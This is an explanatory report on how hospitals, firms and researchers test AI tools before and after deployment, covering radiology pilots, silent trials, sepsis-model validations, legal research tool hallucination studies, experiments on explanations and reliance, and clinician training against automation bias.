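Three of the five tools moved towards use despite performing poorly in their pilots. The managers had stopped trying to measure accuracy precisely and instead considered the consequences of a mistake and what the tool would replace.

The chest tool was the easiest to accept because a radiologist would still read every X-ray. One manager, Leslie, didn't mind if the tool wrongly moved a healthy patient up the queue, as long as it didn't miss patients who really were urgent. The department chair had also already approved the tool. The pilot exposed one problem that the managers could fix themselves, and they did so by having the tool treat an enlarged heart as normal, which changed how many patients it moved to the front.

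The managers went ahead with the bone-age and brain tumour tools because they were unhappy with their existing methods. Vivian called the way they measured tumours "horrible" and thought that "almost anything would be an improvement". This was a weak argument, because she had just watched the tool outline half a scalp. A doctor's rough measurement can be better than a precise measurement of the wrong thing, and the pilot hadn't compared the two. The managers also hoped that the tools would save time, but the pilots hadn't measured whether they did.

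The future of the two breast tools remained unclear. The mammogram pilot had found many errors by the tool and many by radiologists. Radiologists had to spend extra time drawing boxes around each suspicious area for the ultrasound tool, which did not use clinical information they considered important. The managers could not justify the extra cost and risk without a clear benefit.

These decisions were broadly reasonable, but the pilots' scores influenced them less than one might expect. The managers mostly gained a better understanding of their own work. That is useful, but a hospital that wants to know whether a tool is accurate needs a different pilot design.

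### How a silent trial works

A silent trial hides the system's output from staff. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model analysed ultrasound images of babies with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that often goes away but sometimes needs surgery. The researchers hoped it would identify the babies who needed an operation and spare some of the others repeated scans and painful tests.

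The researchers trained the model on images of 1,643 kidneys from 294 patients, holding back a fifth of them for a test, on which it scored an AUC of 0.90. From August to December 2020 they ran it on new patients. Doctors examined and treated the babies as usual, while a separate team recorded the model's predictions. The team later looked up which babies the surgeons had decided to operate on and compared those decisions with the predictions.

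The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. At the chosen cut-off, the model predicted surgery for every one of the 523 kidneys.

The team then looked for the cause. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The researchers had trained the model on JPEG files, and the new images were PNG files. When they saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85.

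This did not show that the model worked, because the researchers had used the same patients to find the fault. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. This time the AUC was 0.91. The model caught 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery, but it also raised a false alarm for nearly half of the others.

The system linked a file format with a kidney disease, a mistake no doctor would have made. The original test could not have revealed this because all its images came from the same collection. A silent trial uses the hospital's real scanners, software and patients, so it can find such faults before they harm anyone.

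Hiding the output also keeps it from changing the outcome. When staff act on a good warning, as the cancer nurse would by treating an expected fever, they may prevent the predicted event, which can make the warning look like a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this made successful models seem to get worse after hospitals adopted them. A prediction can also help make itself come true, because a surgeon who sees that a model predicts an operation may be more inclined to operate.

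A silent trial can't remove every doubt about the ground truth. The Toronto team recorded what the surgeons did, which is not always what the baby needed. Results for small groups are also uncertain. The model caught all six obstructed kidneys among the girls in the second trial, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity for girls could be as low as 61%.

Silent trials work better for predictions that can be checked against an undisputed outcome. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a six-month silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted how long 1,052 heart patients would stay. The hospital knows when each child goes home, so it can compare each prediction with the actual length of stay.

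Silent trials can also be easier to approve. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes a British project that used AI to prioritise chest X-rays and began with the output hidden from radiologists. Because patients' care did not change, local hospital managers could approve the project as a service evaluation.

There are still few published examples. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 records for studies of what happens to medical AI after development and found 18 that qualified. Strong early results often did not last in later tests. Most of the studies came from rich countries, and many were in radiology. Researchers had no agreed standard for silent trials and ran them in different ways.

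### What a silent trial leaves out

A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the output, because they never see it. As *TRIAGE* (2026) points out, a hospital needs another kind of study to learn whether doctors change their decisions because of a system, tire of its alerts or trust it too much.

In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that used a language model to read doctors' notes and find six side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On 263 old notes, it had an F1 score of 0.92 for detecting current side effects. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses real cases or reports false ones. In a three-month silent trial on 884 new notes, the system scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The drop is smaller than it seems, because the later scores also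 covered harder questions, such as whether the doctor blamed the treatment. Still, the system's severity grades matched human reviewers' on only 62% of notes.

The researchers then ran a randomised experiment in which 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without the system. The median time per note was 428 seconds without the system and 242 with it. Staff were also somewhat more likely to get every label right with the system, although the evidence for this was weak. Their accuracy on severity grades alone did not clearly change.

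Staff agreed with each other much more when they used the system. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the severity of current events rose from 0.22–0.51 to 0.82–0.85. People who all follow the same system will agree even where it is wrong, so this rise does not by itself show that their judgments improved. The silent trial could not have revealed the time saved or the risk of shared errors.

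### Testing tools that are already on sale

Many organisations buy an AI system without running a pilot, and outsiders sometimes test it years later. The Epic Sepsis Model went on sale in 2018, and an independent test published in 2021 showed that it missed cases and raised false alarms. Researchers at the University of Michigan could run the test without Epic's help because their hospital used the model and already had its scores and the patients' records.

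*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) reports that Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63 and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Epic had reported a much higher AUC. Part of the gap arose because Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, while the researchers who tested the model used clinical criteria. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." He thought billing codes were too imprecise to matter to doctors or patients.

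The model also used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so some of the model's correct predictions may have given them no new information. Results varied widely in later tests at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model did worse than guessing in one place and fairly well in another.

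In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. This time the results were consistent with Epic's own figures.

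The new version still raises many false alarms. At a cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. On a scale of 0 to 100, the right cut-off was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had copied Emory's setting, so a local pilot is worth running even when others have tested a tool well.

Staff could see the new version's alerts during the study, so it was not a proper silent trial. They may have ordered more tests or antibiotics in response, which could have made the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and couldn't turn them off.

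The old model remained in use after the 2021 test. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used it, while 95 used the new version.

Lawyers' tools can be harder for outsiders to test, because the company decides who gets an account. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly 200 legal questions and put them to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The companies had promoted their tools as a safeguard against the invented cases that chatbots produce, but the LexisNexis tool gave false or unsupported answers to about 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool to about a third. GPT-4, without a legal database to search, did worse than either.

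Thomson Reuters did not at first give the researchers access to its Westlaw tool, so in 2024 they published results for another of its products, Ask Practical Law AI. After the company objected that this was the wrong product for such questions, the researchers got access to the Westlaw tool and added it to the study. A company that dislikes a result has a good reason to cooperate with further testing, but it can also refuse. LexisNexis withdrew from a 2025 comparison of legal tools by the testing company Vals AI before the results came out. A buyer who reads only published comparisons may therefore see just the tools whose makers expected them to do well.

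Software licences sometimes forbid customers to publish test results without the seller's permission. These terms are called DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s embarrassed the database company Oracle. A customer bound by one can still run a pilot for its own use, but other customers can't learn from the results and have to run their own tests or do without.

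Even where researchers are free to publish, much of the evidence comes from manufacturers. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) looked at 36 AI products that analyse images of the eye. It found no peer-reviewed evidence for 19% of them, and only 38% of the studies it did find were independent of the manufacturer.

### How long does the result last?

A pilot's result can go out of date if the model or its surroundings change. The radiology tools that Lebovitz and colleagues studied did not change, because American rules at the time required developers to submit a fixed version for approval and to get new approval for any improvement. A hospital would therefore still have had the same version months after testing it.

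A pilot might not have the same patients, scanners or file formats as later use. *Validation is not enough* (2026) describes medical AI systems that deteriorated after hospitals began to use them. In two of them, the AUC stayed close to its original value while the risk estimates became inaccurate, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would not have noticed. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model starts to report twice each patient's true risk, the ranking stays the same, but a hospital that acts on any risk above 20% will now act on patients whose true risk is just over 10%.

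General-purpose language models change much faster. By late 2026, the leading developers were releasing new ones every few weeks or months. A department that needs five months to collect enough cases may finish its pilot after its supplier has moved to another model. The new model will often be better on average, but it may fail on cases that the old one got right, and staff who have learned the old model's weaknesses may miss these failures.

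Publication takes even longer. Gallifant and colleagues ran their silent trial from May to July 2025 with the model GPT-4.1-mini and published the results at the end of October 2026. A hospital that read the paper and wanted to build such a system would probably choose a newer model, whose scores nobody had measured. Readers often can't tell which version a result applies to. Only 27% of the studies in the review of eye products reported the version.

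An organisation doesn't have to start again with each new version of a system, because it can keep the correct answers from its pilot, which are usually the expensive part to establish. Running the immunotherapy system cost about two cents per note, so rerunning all 884 notes would cost less than $20. A hospital that stores its test cases and runs them through every new version before staff get it can find many new faults within a day. It still needs some fresh cases now and then, since old ones gradually stop resembling its current patients. It also needs to know when the model has changed, so it would do well to require notice of updates in the contract.

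## Can explanations take the place of testing?

Explanations can rarely take the place of testing. In most experiments, they did not help people tell correct AI results from wrong ones, and sometimes they made people more likely to accept both. Explanations help when they let people check an answer faster than they could work it out themselves, but checking one answer shows little about how often the system is wrong.

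If explanations could take the place of testing, a department that needs five months to collect enough test cases could instead install a tool that shows its reasons. A radiologist who saw that the tool had reacted to a rib would know to ignore its finding. This works only if the explanation reflects what the tool did and the radiologist can recognise a bad explanation.

### Four kinds of explanation

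Feature weights usually appear as a bar chart showing how much each piece of information raised or lowered a score. Developers can read the weights of a simple formula directly but have to estimate them for a neural network. Ribeiro and colleagues' *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced LIME, which makes many small changes to the details of a case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP, another common method, adds the details one at a time and averages each detail's effect over all possible orders.

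Suppose a risk score gives a typical defendant a 20% chance of reoffending. The score is 30% if the only other input is that he is young, 40% if it is that he has earlier convictions, and 70% with both. Youth adds 10 points when it is included first and 30 when it is included second, so its weight is the average, 20. Convictions add 20 or 40 points, so their weight is 30. The two weights correctly add up to the 50-point rise, but they don't show that 20 of those points come from the combination. A lawyer who saw a chart of the weights might think that youth would add 20 points for a client with no convictions, when it would add only 10.

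Highlighting applies the same idea to images and text. The software can cover one patch of a scan at a time and measure how much the output changes, or calculate how sensitive the output is to the brightness of each point. It then colours the areas that affect the output most. In text it marks words, which can be uninformative on their own. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a system that checks a claim about the Rodney King riots. The highlighted words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", and a reader couldn't tell from these that the system had matched "the most populous county in the USA" with Los Angeles County.

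A system can also show similar cases, such as three earlier patients with their scans and diagnoses. A neural network computes a set of numbers from each scan, called its internal representation, and the system picks the cases whose representations are closest to that of the new scan.

A language model may give written reasons after choosing an answer, or it may write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. Researchers call the second method chain of thought. They introduced it mainly because it makes answers more accurate, and users later began to read it as an explanation.

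### Does an explanation reflect what the system did?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the system reached its output. All four kinds of explanation can be convincing without being faithful. The weighted sum that LIME fits only approximates the system's behavior. A system such as the Toronto kidney model, which had come to depend on a file format, could have shown a doctor three convincing examples of earlier kidneys without revealing that dependence. A language model can write a sensible justification that doesn't reflect how it produced its answer.

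Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the system's input or the model itself. If the highlighted words are the ones the system relied on, deleting them should make it less confident in its answer, and keeping only those words should leave the answer the same. For images, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* describes a test in which researchers scramble the model's parameters. If the coloured map looks much the same afterwards, it can't have shown what the model had learned. To test written reasons, researchers can insert a word into the input that changes the answer and check whether the reasons mention it.

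None of these tests is conclusive, because nobody can observe a model's true reasoning and compare the explanation with it. Deleting words, for instance, can leave odd text that confuses the system for other reasons. Sun trained models to score better on one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness, but the gains often did not carry over to other measures.

Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less than one might expect when a professional is deciding a single case. If a tool labels a spot cancerous because of its ragged edge and accurately shows this, the radiologist still has to decide whether it is cancer. They cite studies in which people made no better decisions with models simple enough to read directly than with approximate explanations of black boxes. Faithfulness probably matters more to a developer looking for faults, who needs to know what the system reacted to.

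### Explanations compared with feedback

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared explanations with outcome feedback. They ran the same experiment twice, with 800 lay participants and then another 711. Participants read about 12 couples who had met at a speed-dating event, including their ages and ratings of each other, and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. The first two couples were for practice. Participants then went through the couples again with forecasts from an AI system that was about 79% accurate, and could revise their estimates. They earned more money for more accurate estimates.

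Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions. One third saw only the system's forecast, one third also saw a SHAP chart of what influenced the system's forecasts overall, and the rest saw the forecast and a LIME chart of what influenced the forecast for that couple. After each revised estimate, half of each group learned whether the couple had gone on a second date.

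The measure of trust was how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI forecast − first estimate).

If someone first says 30%, the AI forecasts 70% and she changes her answer to 50%, she has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the forecast, so the weight is 0.5. If she goes to 90%, the weight is 1.5, which Ahn and colleagues call overshooting. If she drops to 20%, the weight is −0.25, and she has contradicted the AI. Ahn and colleagues left out cases where her first estimate was already within 15 points of the forecast.

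The table shows the estimated effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results varied. An asterisk marks effects that are unlikely to be due to chance. A negative effect on error means greater accuracy.

| Participants received | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Error, first experiment | Error, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | +0.30* | +0.27* | −0.16* | −0.05 |
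| Overall chart | +0.15* | +0.09 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Chart for each couple | +0.13 | +0.14 | −0.05 | +0.01 |

Feedback reliably raised trust. The charts may have raised it a little, since all four estimates are positive, but the one significant result depended on which cases the researchers excluded. Feedback modestly improved accuracy in the first experiment but did not clearly improve it in the second. The charts did not clearly improve accuracy in either experiment, and adding a chart to feedback made no detectable difference. Confusion probably does not explain the charts' weak effect, because no participant reported difficulty understanding the system.

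### Why more trust brought little more accuracy

Ahn and colleagues found that feedback made people's revisions more extreme. Overshooting rose from 8.5% of cases to 21.3%, and contradiction from 3.2% to 6.6%. People who got feedback made more very small errors but also more very large ones, and the two effects partly cancelled out.

Overshooting was less harmful than it sounds. The curve that Ahn and colleagues fitted to their data peaks at a weight of about 2, so people did best on average when they moved about twice the distance from their first estimate to the forecast. This is partly because of how the researchers measured error. If a couple has a 70% chance of a second date, someone who answers 70% will be off by 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 on average, whereas someone who answers 100% will be off by only 0.30. The second answer has a smaller average error but is completely wrong three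 times in ten. Contradicting the AI, by contrast, usually made estimates worse.

People also gave too much weight to single cases. After moving towards an AI forecast that turned out worse than their own first estimate, participants tended to trust the next forecast less and make a larger error in their next estimate. The AI was still better than most participants on average, so one bad forecast was a poor reason to trust it less.

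Another, simpler reason is probably that neither feedback nor a chart shows which of the next forecasts will be wrong. Someone who knows that the system gave a lot of weight to how attractive two people found each other still doesn't know whether the two will meet again.

The experiment is a poor model of a pilot test, because ten couples are far too few to measure a system's accuracy and the participants were not professionals. But it counts against the idea that an explanation can replace a track record, since even ten outcomes affected trust more than a chart did.

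### Written reasons can be persuasive without being useful

Fluent written reasons might work better than bar charts, which are rather dry. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested written reasons in *AI Knows Best* with 47 trained tutors and 48 lay participants, who judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise mentions the student's effort, for example, instead of just saying "good job". Each participant made 20 judgements with each of five displays: no AI, GPT-4's verdict alone, the verdict with written reasons, the verdict with highlighted phrases, and the verdict with both. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

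| Display | Tutors' errors when AI was wrong | Lay participants' errors when AI was wrong | Tutors' overall accuracy | Lay participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 54% | 70% | 71% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 76% | 70% | 74% |
| Verdict and reasons | 75% | 80% | 73% | 75% |
| Verdict and highlights | 65% | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Verdict, reasons and highlights | 72% | 84% | 73% | 77% |

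Written reasons made people significantly more likely to accept the AI's wrong verdicts, while highlights did not. The reasons also made people less likely to reject correct verdicts, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Because explanations took time to read, a judgement took between 10 and 13 seconds with any explanation, compared with about six or seven with the bare verdict.

Each person saw only four wrong verdicts per display, and those cases were evidently hard, because people without AI also got about half of them wrong. The tutors followed the AI less than the lay participants did and were slightly less accurate as a result. Nobody's average reached the 80% they would have scored by accepting every verdict.

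Giving people reasons for an AI system's output does not always make them over-rely on it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 lay participants acted as fact-checkers. For each of eight claims, they saw an AI system's verdict and how certain it was, as a percentage, and could open the two documents it had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group got written reasons for the verdict, another got them for the system's uncertainty, and a third got no real explanation.

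Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and neither kind of written reason made a significant difference. They said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen. Warren and colleagues think access to the evidence kept the reasons from misleading people. That is plausible, but every participant could open the documents, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without that access.

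In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the AI's prediction first and an explanation afterwards. When the prediction was wrong, which is when an explanation should have been most useful, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after they saw it. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

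The 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* fit this pattern. The review lists explanations that use similar cases or feature weights as having no effect on appropriate reliance, and methods that make people think before they accept advice as improving it. But each finding is based on only a few experiments, and 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants or other novices.

### What happens with clinicians?

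Professionals know more than lay participants, so they may be better at spotting a bad reason. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging recent trial in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. Some worked without AI. The others got one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

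Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. However, GPT-4 also got more cases right when it reasoned step by step, 16 of 20 compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. One case is worth five points, so better advice could account for much of the 7.2-point difference. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where every version of the AI's output was equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94% with the reasoning and 90% with the diagnosis alone, but the difference was not significant. Across all the cases, radiologists who saw the reasoning were still more accurate after adjusting for whether the AI's output was correct.

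Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the AI's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find its errors, but their data support this only in comparison with a list of five possible diagnoses. When the AI's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the same diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. Those who saw the reasoning did so in 30% of cases, and those who saw only the AI's diagnosis did so in 25% to 31%. The list may have done harm by making radiologists less likely to think of diagnoses that weren't on it.

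Explanations have done little to protect clinicians from a biased system. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased predictions made clinicians less accurate, and standard explanations did not prevent this. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that the 457 clinicians were diagnosing acute respiratory failure, and that biased predictions with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The biased predictions would have lowered accuracy anyway, so this figure doesn't mean that the explanations did harm, but clinicians who had them still failed to recognise the bias.

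The effect of explanations seems to depend on the user's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-diagnosis experiments in which explanations made lay participants more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Both results would make sense if explanations sway people with less knowledge more easily, which helps them when the advice is good and harms them when it is bad.

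The kind of explanation matters too. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* also cites an experiment by Prinster and colleagues, in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the X-ray than with explanations that compared it with typical examples. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* reviews three small studies of prostate MRI. In one, ten radiologists gave coloured maps poor ratings, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. In another, such maps did not help ten radiologists detect more lesions. In the third, seven radiologists used interactive explanations that referred to clinical concepts, and they reported better understanding and scored scans more accurately. The studies differed in other ways, so the kind of explanation may not fully account for the difference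 in results.

Good trials are still scarce. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* found only ten studies in which experts or other readers had assessed the explanations, and only three that evaluated whether the explanations were useful in the clinic. In the wider review by Jackson and colleagues, clinicians' attitudes to AI and the correctness of its advice had more consistent effects than explainability.

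### When an explanation makes checking faster

Fok and Weld argue that these results are mixed because an explanation improves decisions only if it helps a person verify the answer. Most explanations, they say, instead describe how the system reached its answer.

Their example is a maze. An AI system says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person can either believe it or solve the maze herself. If the system draws its path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking a path is much quicker than finding one, so she can accept the good answers and spend her effort on the bad ones. She could then do better than the system alone, even if the system is worse at mazes than she is. (The check is a little one-sided, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists.)

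Fok and Weld compiled earlier experiments on 29 tasks, including loan decisions, fake reviews and trivia questions. In five tasks, the explanations allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with AI did better than both people alone and AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and another researcher might have sorted some of them differently.

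The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea more directly. Participants had to pick the correct exit out of four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its choice, while others also saw its path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. It also reduced over-reliance in the later experiment that paid bonuses for correct answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried giving the same path in words, such as "left, up, right". This was tedious to follow, and people over-relied on the AI as much as they did with no explanation. When the path instead turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people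 tried this version.

These explanations were unusually helpful because the researchers made sure every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. Real systems don't guarantee this. For many professionals, the closest equivalent is a cited passage. If a chatbot tells a lawyer that a contract allows 30 days to pay and shows her the clause, she can check the answer by reading one sentence instead of 40 pages.

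A passage like this can partly make up for a lack of testing. In the earlier example, a three-minute check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 6.25%. If a passage beside the answer cuts the check to 30 seconds and the lawyer still catches as many errors, that threshold falls to about 1%. She can then rely on a much rougher idea of how often the chatbot is wrong, because checking is worthwhile unless errors are very rare.

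But a reader who checks the passage can confirm only what it states, and could miss a later clause that changes the payment terms. Some results, such as risk scores, have no comparable passage to check.

People also have to look at the passage. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), users of ChatGPT pointed at about 22% of its references and clicked on about 12%, and users of the other chatbots looked at even fewer. Users were still mostly satisfied with the answers, even those from a system whose references were less accurate.

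People check the source text more often when it is close at hand. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, the documents opened on the same page, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The share may be lower in ordinary use, since judging the AI was the participants' whole task. Written reasons reduced the share to 55–57%, compared with 83% among participants who didn't get them. A designer of such a tool for lawyers might therefore do better to show the clause first and put the chatbot's reasons behind a button.

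### Has research on models' internals helped yet?

Some researchers try to explain a model by studying the numbers inside it. These are hard to interpret because each number is involved in many concepts. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second neural network that converts the numbers into a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. Researchers then look at what activates each entry and label it with a concept, such as a disease or body part.

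Medical experts can make sense of some of these descriptions. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five experts read a description and a medical passage and predicted whether the passage would activate the described entry in a system for searching medical texts. Their combined predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages. The researchers had chosen the entries from the 60 that were easiest to interpret, so entries outside that group would probably have been harder. The test also didn't measure whether the experts could use the descriptions to find better texts or notice a bad search result.

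*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) found entries in models of CT and MRI images that correspond to anatomy, and calls this a step toward interpretable medical AI. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders in language models and concluded that differences in the studies' aims and designs make it hard to judge how effective the method is.

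None of this is evidence that the research has yet given working professionals something they can use. Such evidence would require a trial in which, for example, radiologists with such descriptions rejected more of a tool's mistakes than radiologists without them.

People who test systems may benefit sooner. An engineer who found that a kidney model had an entry for the file format could have corrected the fault before the silent trial in Toronto. But she would have had to recognise that entry among thousands, and the hospital would still have needed the trial to check whether the corrected model worked on its own patients.

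## Does training teach professionals when to rely on AI?

Training can help professionals benefit more from an AI system, but there is little evidence that it teaches them to recognise the system's mistakes. The evidence is weakest for general courses. Teaching people where a particular system fails has worked for some tasks but not others. In the best experiment on practice, novices improved because they accepted more of the AI's correct advice.

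"Training" can mean three different things. A law firm that gives its lawyers a chatbot could teach a general course in AI literacy, which covers how language models work, how to write instructions for them and why they make things up. The firm could also tell the lawyers about this chatbot's strengths and limits, for example that it summarises contracts well but often gets tax cases wrong. Or it could have them work through practice cases and then show them the right answers. A lawyer who has taken only the general course knows that the chatbot makes mistakes, but not which of its summaries to doubt.

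### What professionals want to know

For *Hello AI* (2019), researchers at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the system's known strengths and weaknesses, its medical point of view and what its developers had designed it to do best. They compared this with what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion.

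In *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) showed 12 health professionals and four students a tutorial about a system that assesses how well stroke patients move. The tutorial gave standard accuracy scores, but the participants also wanted a benchmark to compare the scores with, an account of the practical benefits, and a chance to try the system.

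In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) describe how the Google team then tried to write onboarding materials that answered the pathologists' questions, but often couldn't. Pathologists wanted to know how the model performed on difficult samples, such as crushed tissue, but the developers had labelled their images only by the grade of cancer. They added finer labels later, mainly to improve the model. Different engineers also knew about different odd errors, such as the model marking half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, which no pathologist would do.

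The pathologists' questions also led the developers to adjust the model to miss fewer tumours. The pathologists worried much more about missed tumours than about false alarms, which they expected to catch themselves.

The finished slides described the training data, the experts who supplied the ground truth, and the model's strengths and weaknesses compared with those of general pathologists. The rule pathologists found most useful was for cases where they were unsure whether a cancer was grade group 1, the mildest, or grade group 2. It advised them to consider the AI's answer carefully if that answer was group 1, because doctors sometimes grade group 1 cancers as group 2 and the model was better at telling the two apart. A pathologist can apply this rule without knowing how the model works, because she knows when she is unsure and can see the AI's answer.

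Twenty pathologists read the slides and then received a short reminder every week for eight weeks. Of the 17 who answered questions at the end, nine mentioned the rule. These nine were 78% accurate with AI and 71% without it, a gain of about seven points. The other eight were 72% accurate with AI and 69% without it, a gain of about three points.

The rule may well have caused this difference, but Cai and colleagues thought of the comparison only afterwards, and more attentive pathologists would probably be better at both remembering a rule and using AI. Every participant also received the slides, so nobody knows how the pathologists would have done without them.

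### General courses

Two randomised trials in Pakistan tested doctors who had taken a general course. In one, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors completed up to six written cases in 75 minutes. The trial's registration, Akhtar's *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, specifies at least ten hours of training in using ChatGPT-4o, writing instructions for it and evaluating its answers. Doctors with access to the model scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. But the model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who could use it, so even after the course they would have done better on average by copying its answers.

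The other trial shows why copying is risky. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* studied 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. Researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations available to half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3% and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

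This figure understates the harm from a wrong recommendation, because it is an average over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop in each was about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given the flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

Neither trial shows what the training contributed, because every participant had received it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model made no significant difference to 50 American doctors, but it is a poor comparison for the first trial because the Pakistani doctors had much more room to improve. They scored 42.6% without AI, while the American doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored 75% on similar written cases.

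A newer trial suggests that general training in AI leaves a gap that information about a model's reliability can partly fill. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) again planted errors in three of six cases, this time in recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. All 72 doctors had training in AI. Half of them also saw how accurate the model had been in standard tests and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating supplied by three other language models and a coloured traffic light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The trial can't separate the effect of the overall accuracy figure from that of the traffic light, though only the traffic light could help a doctor identify which case to look at again.

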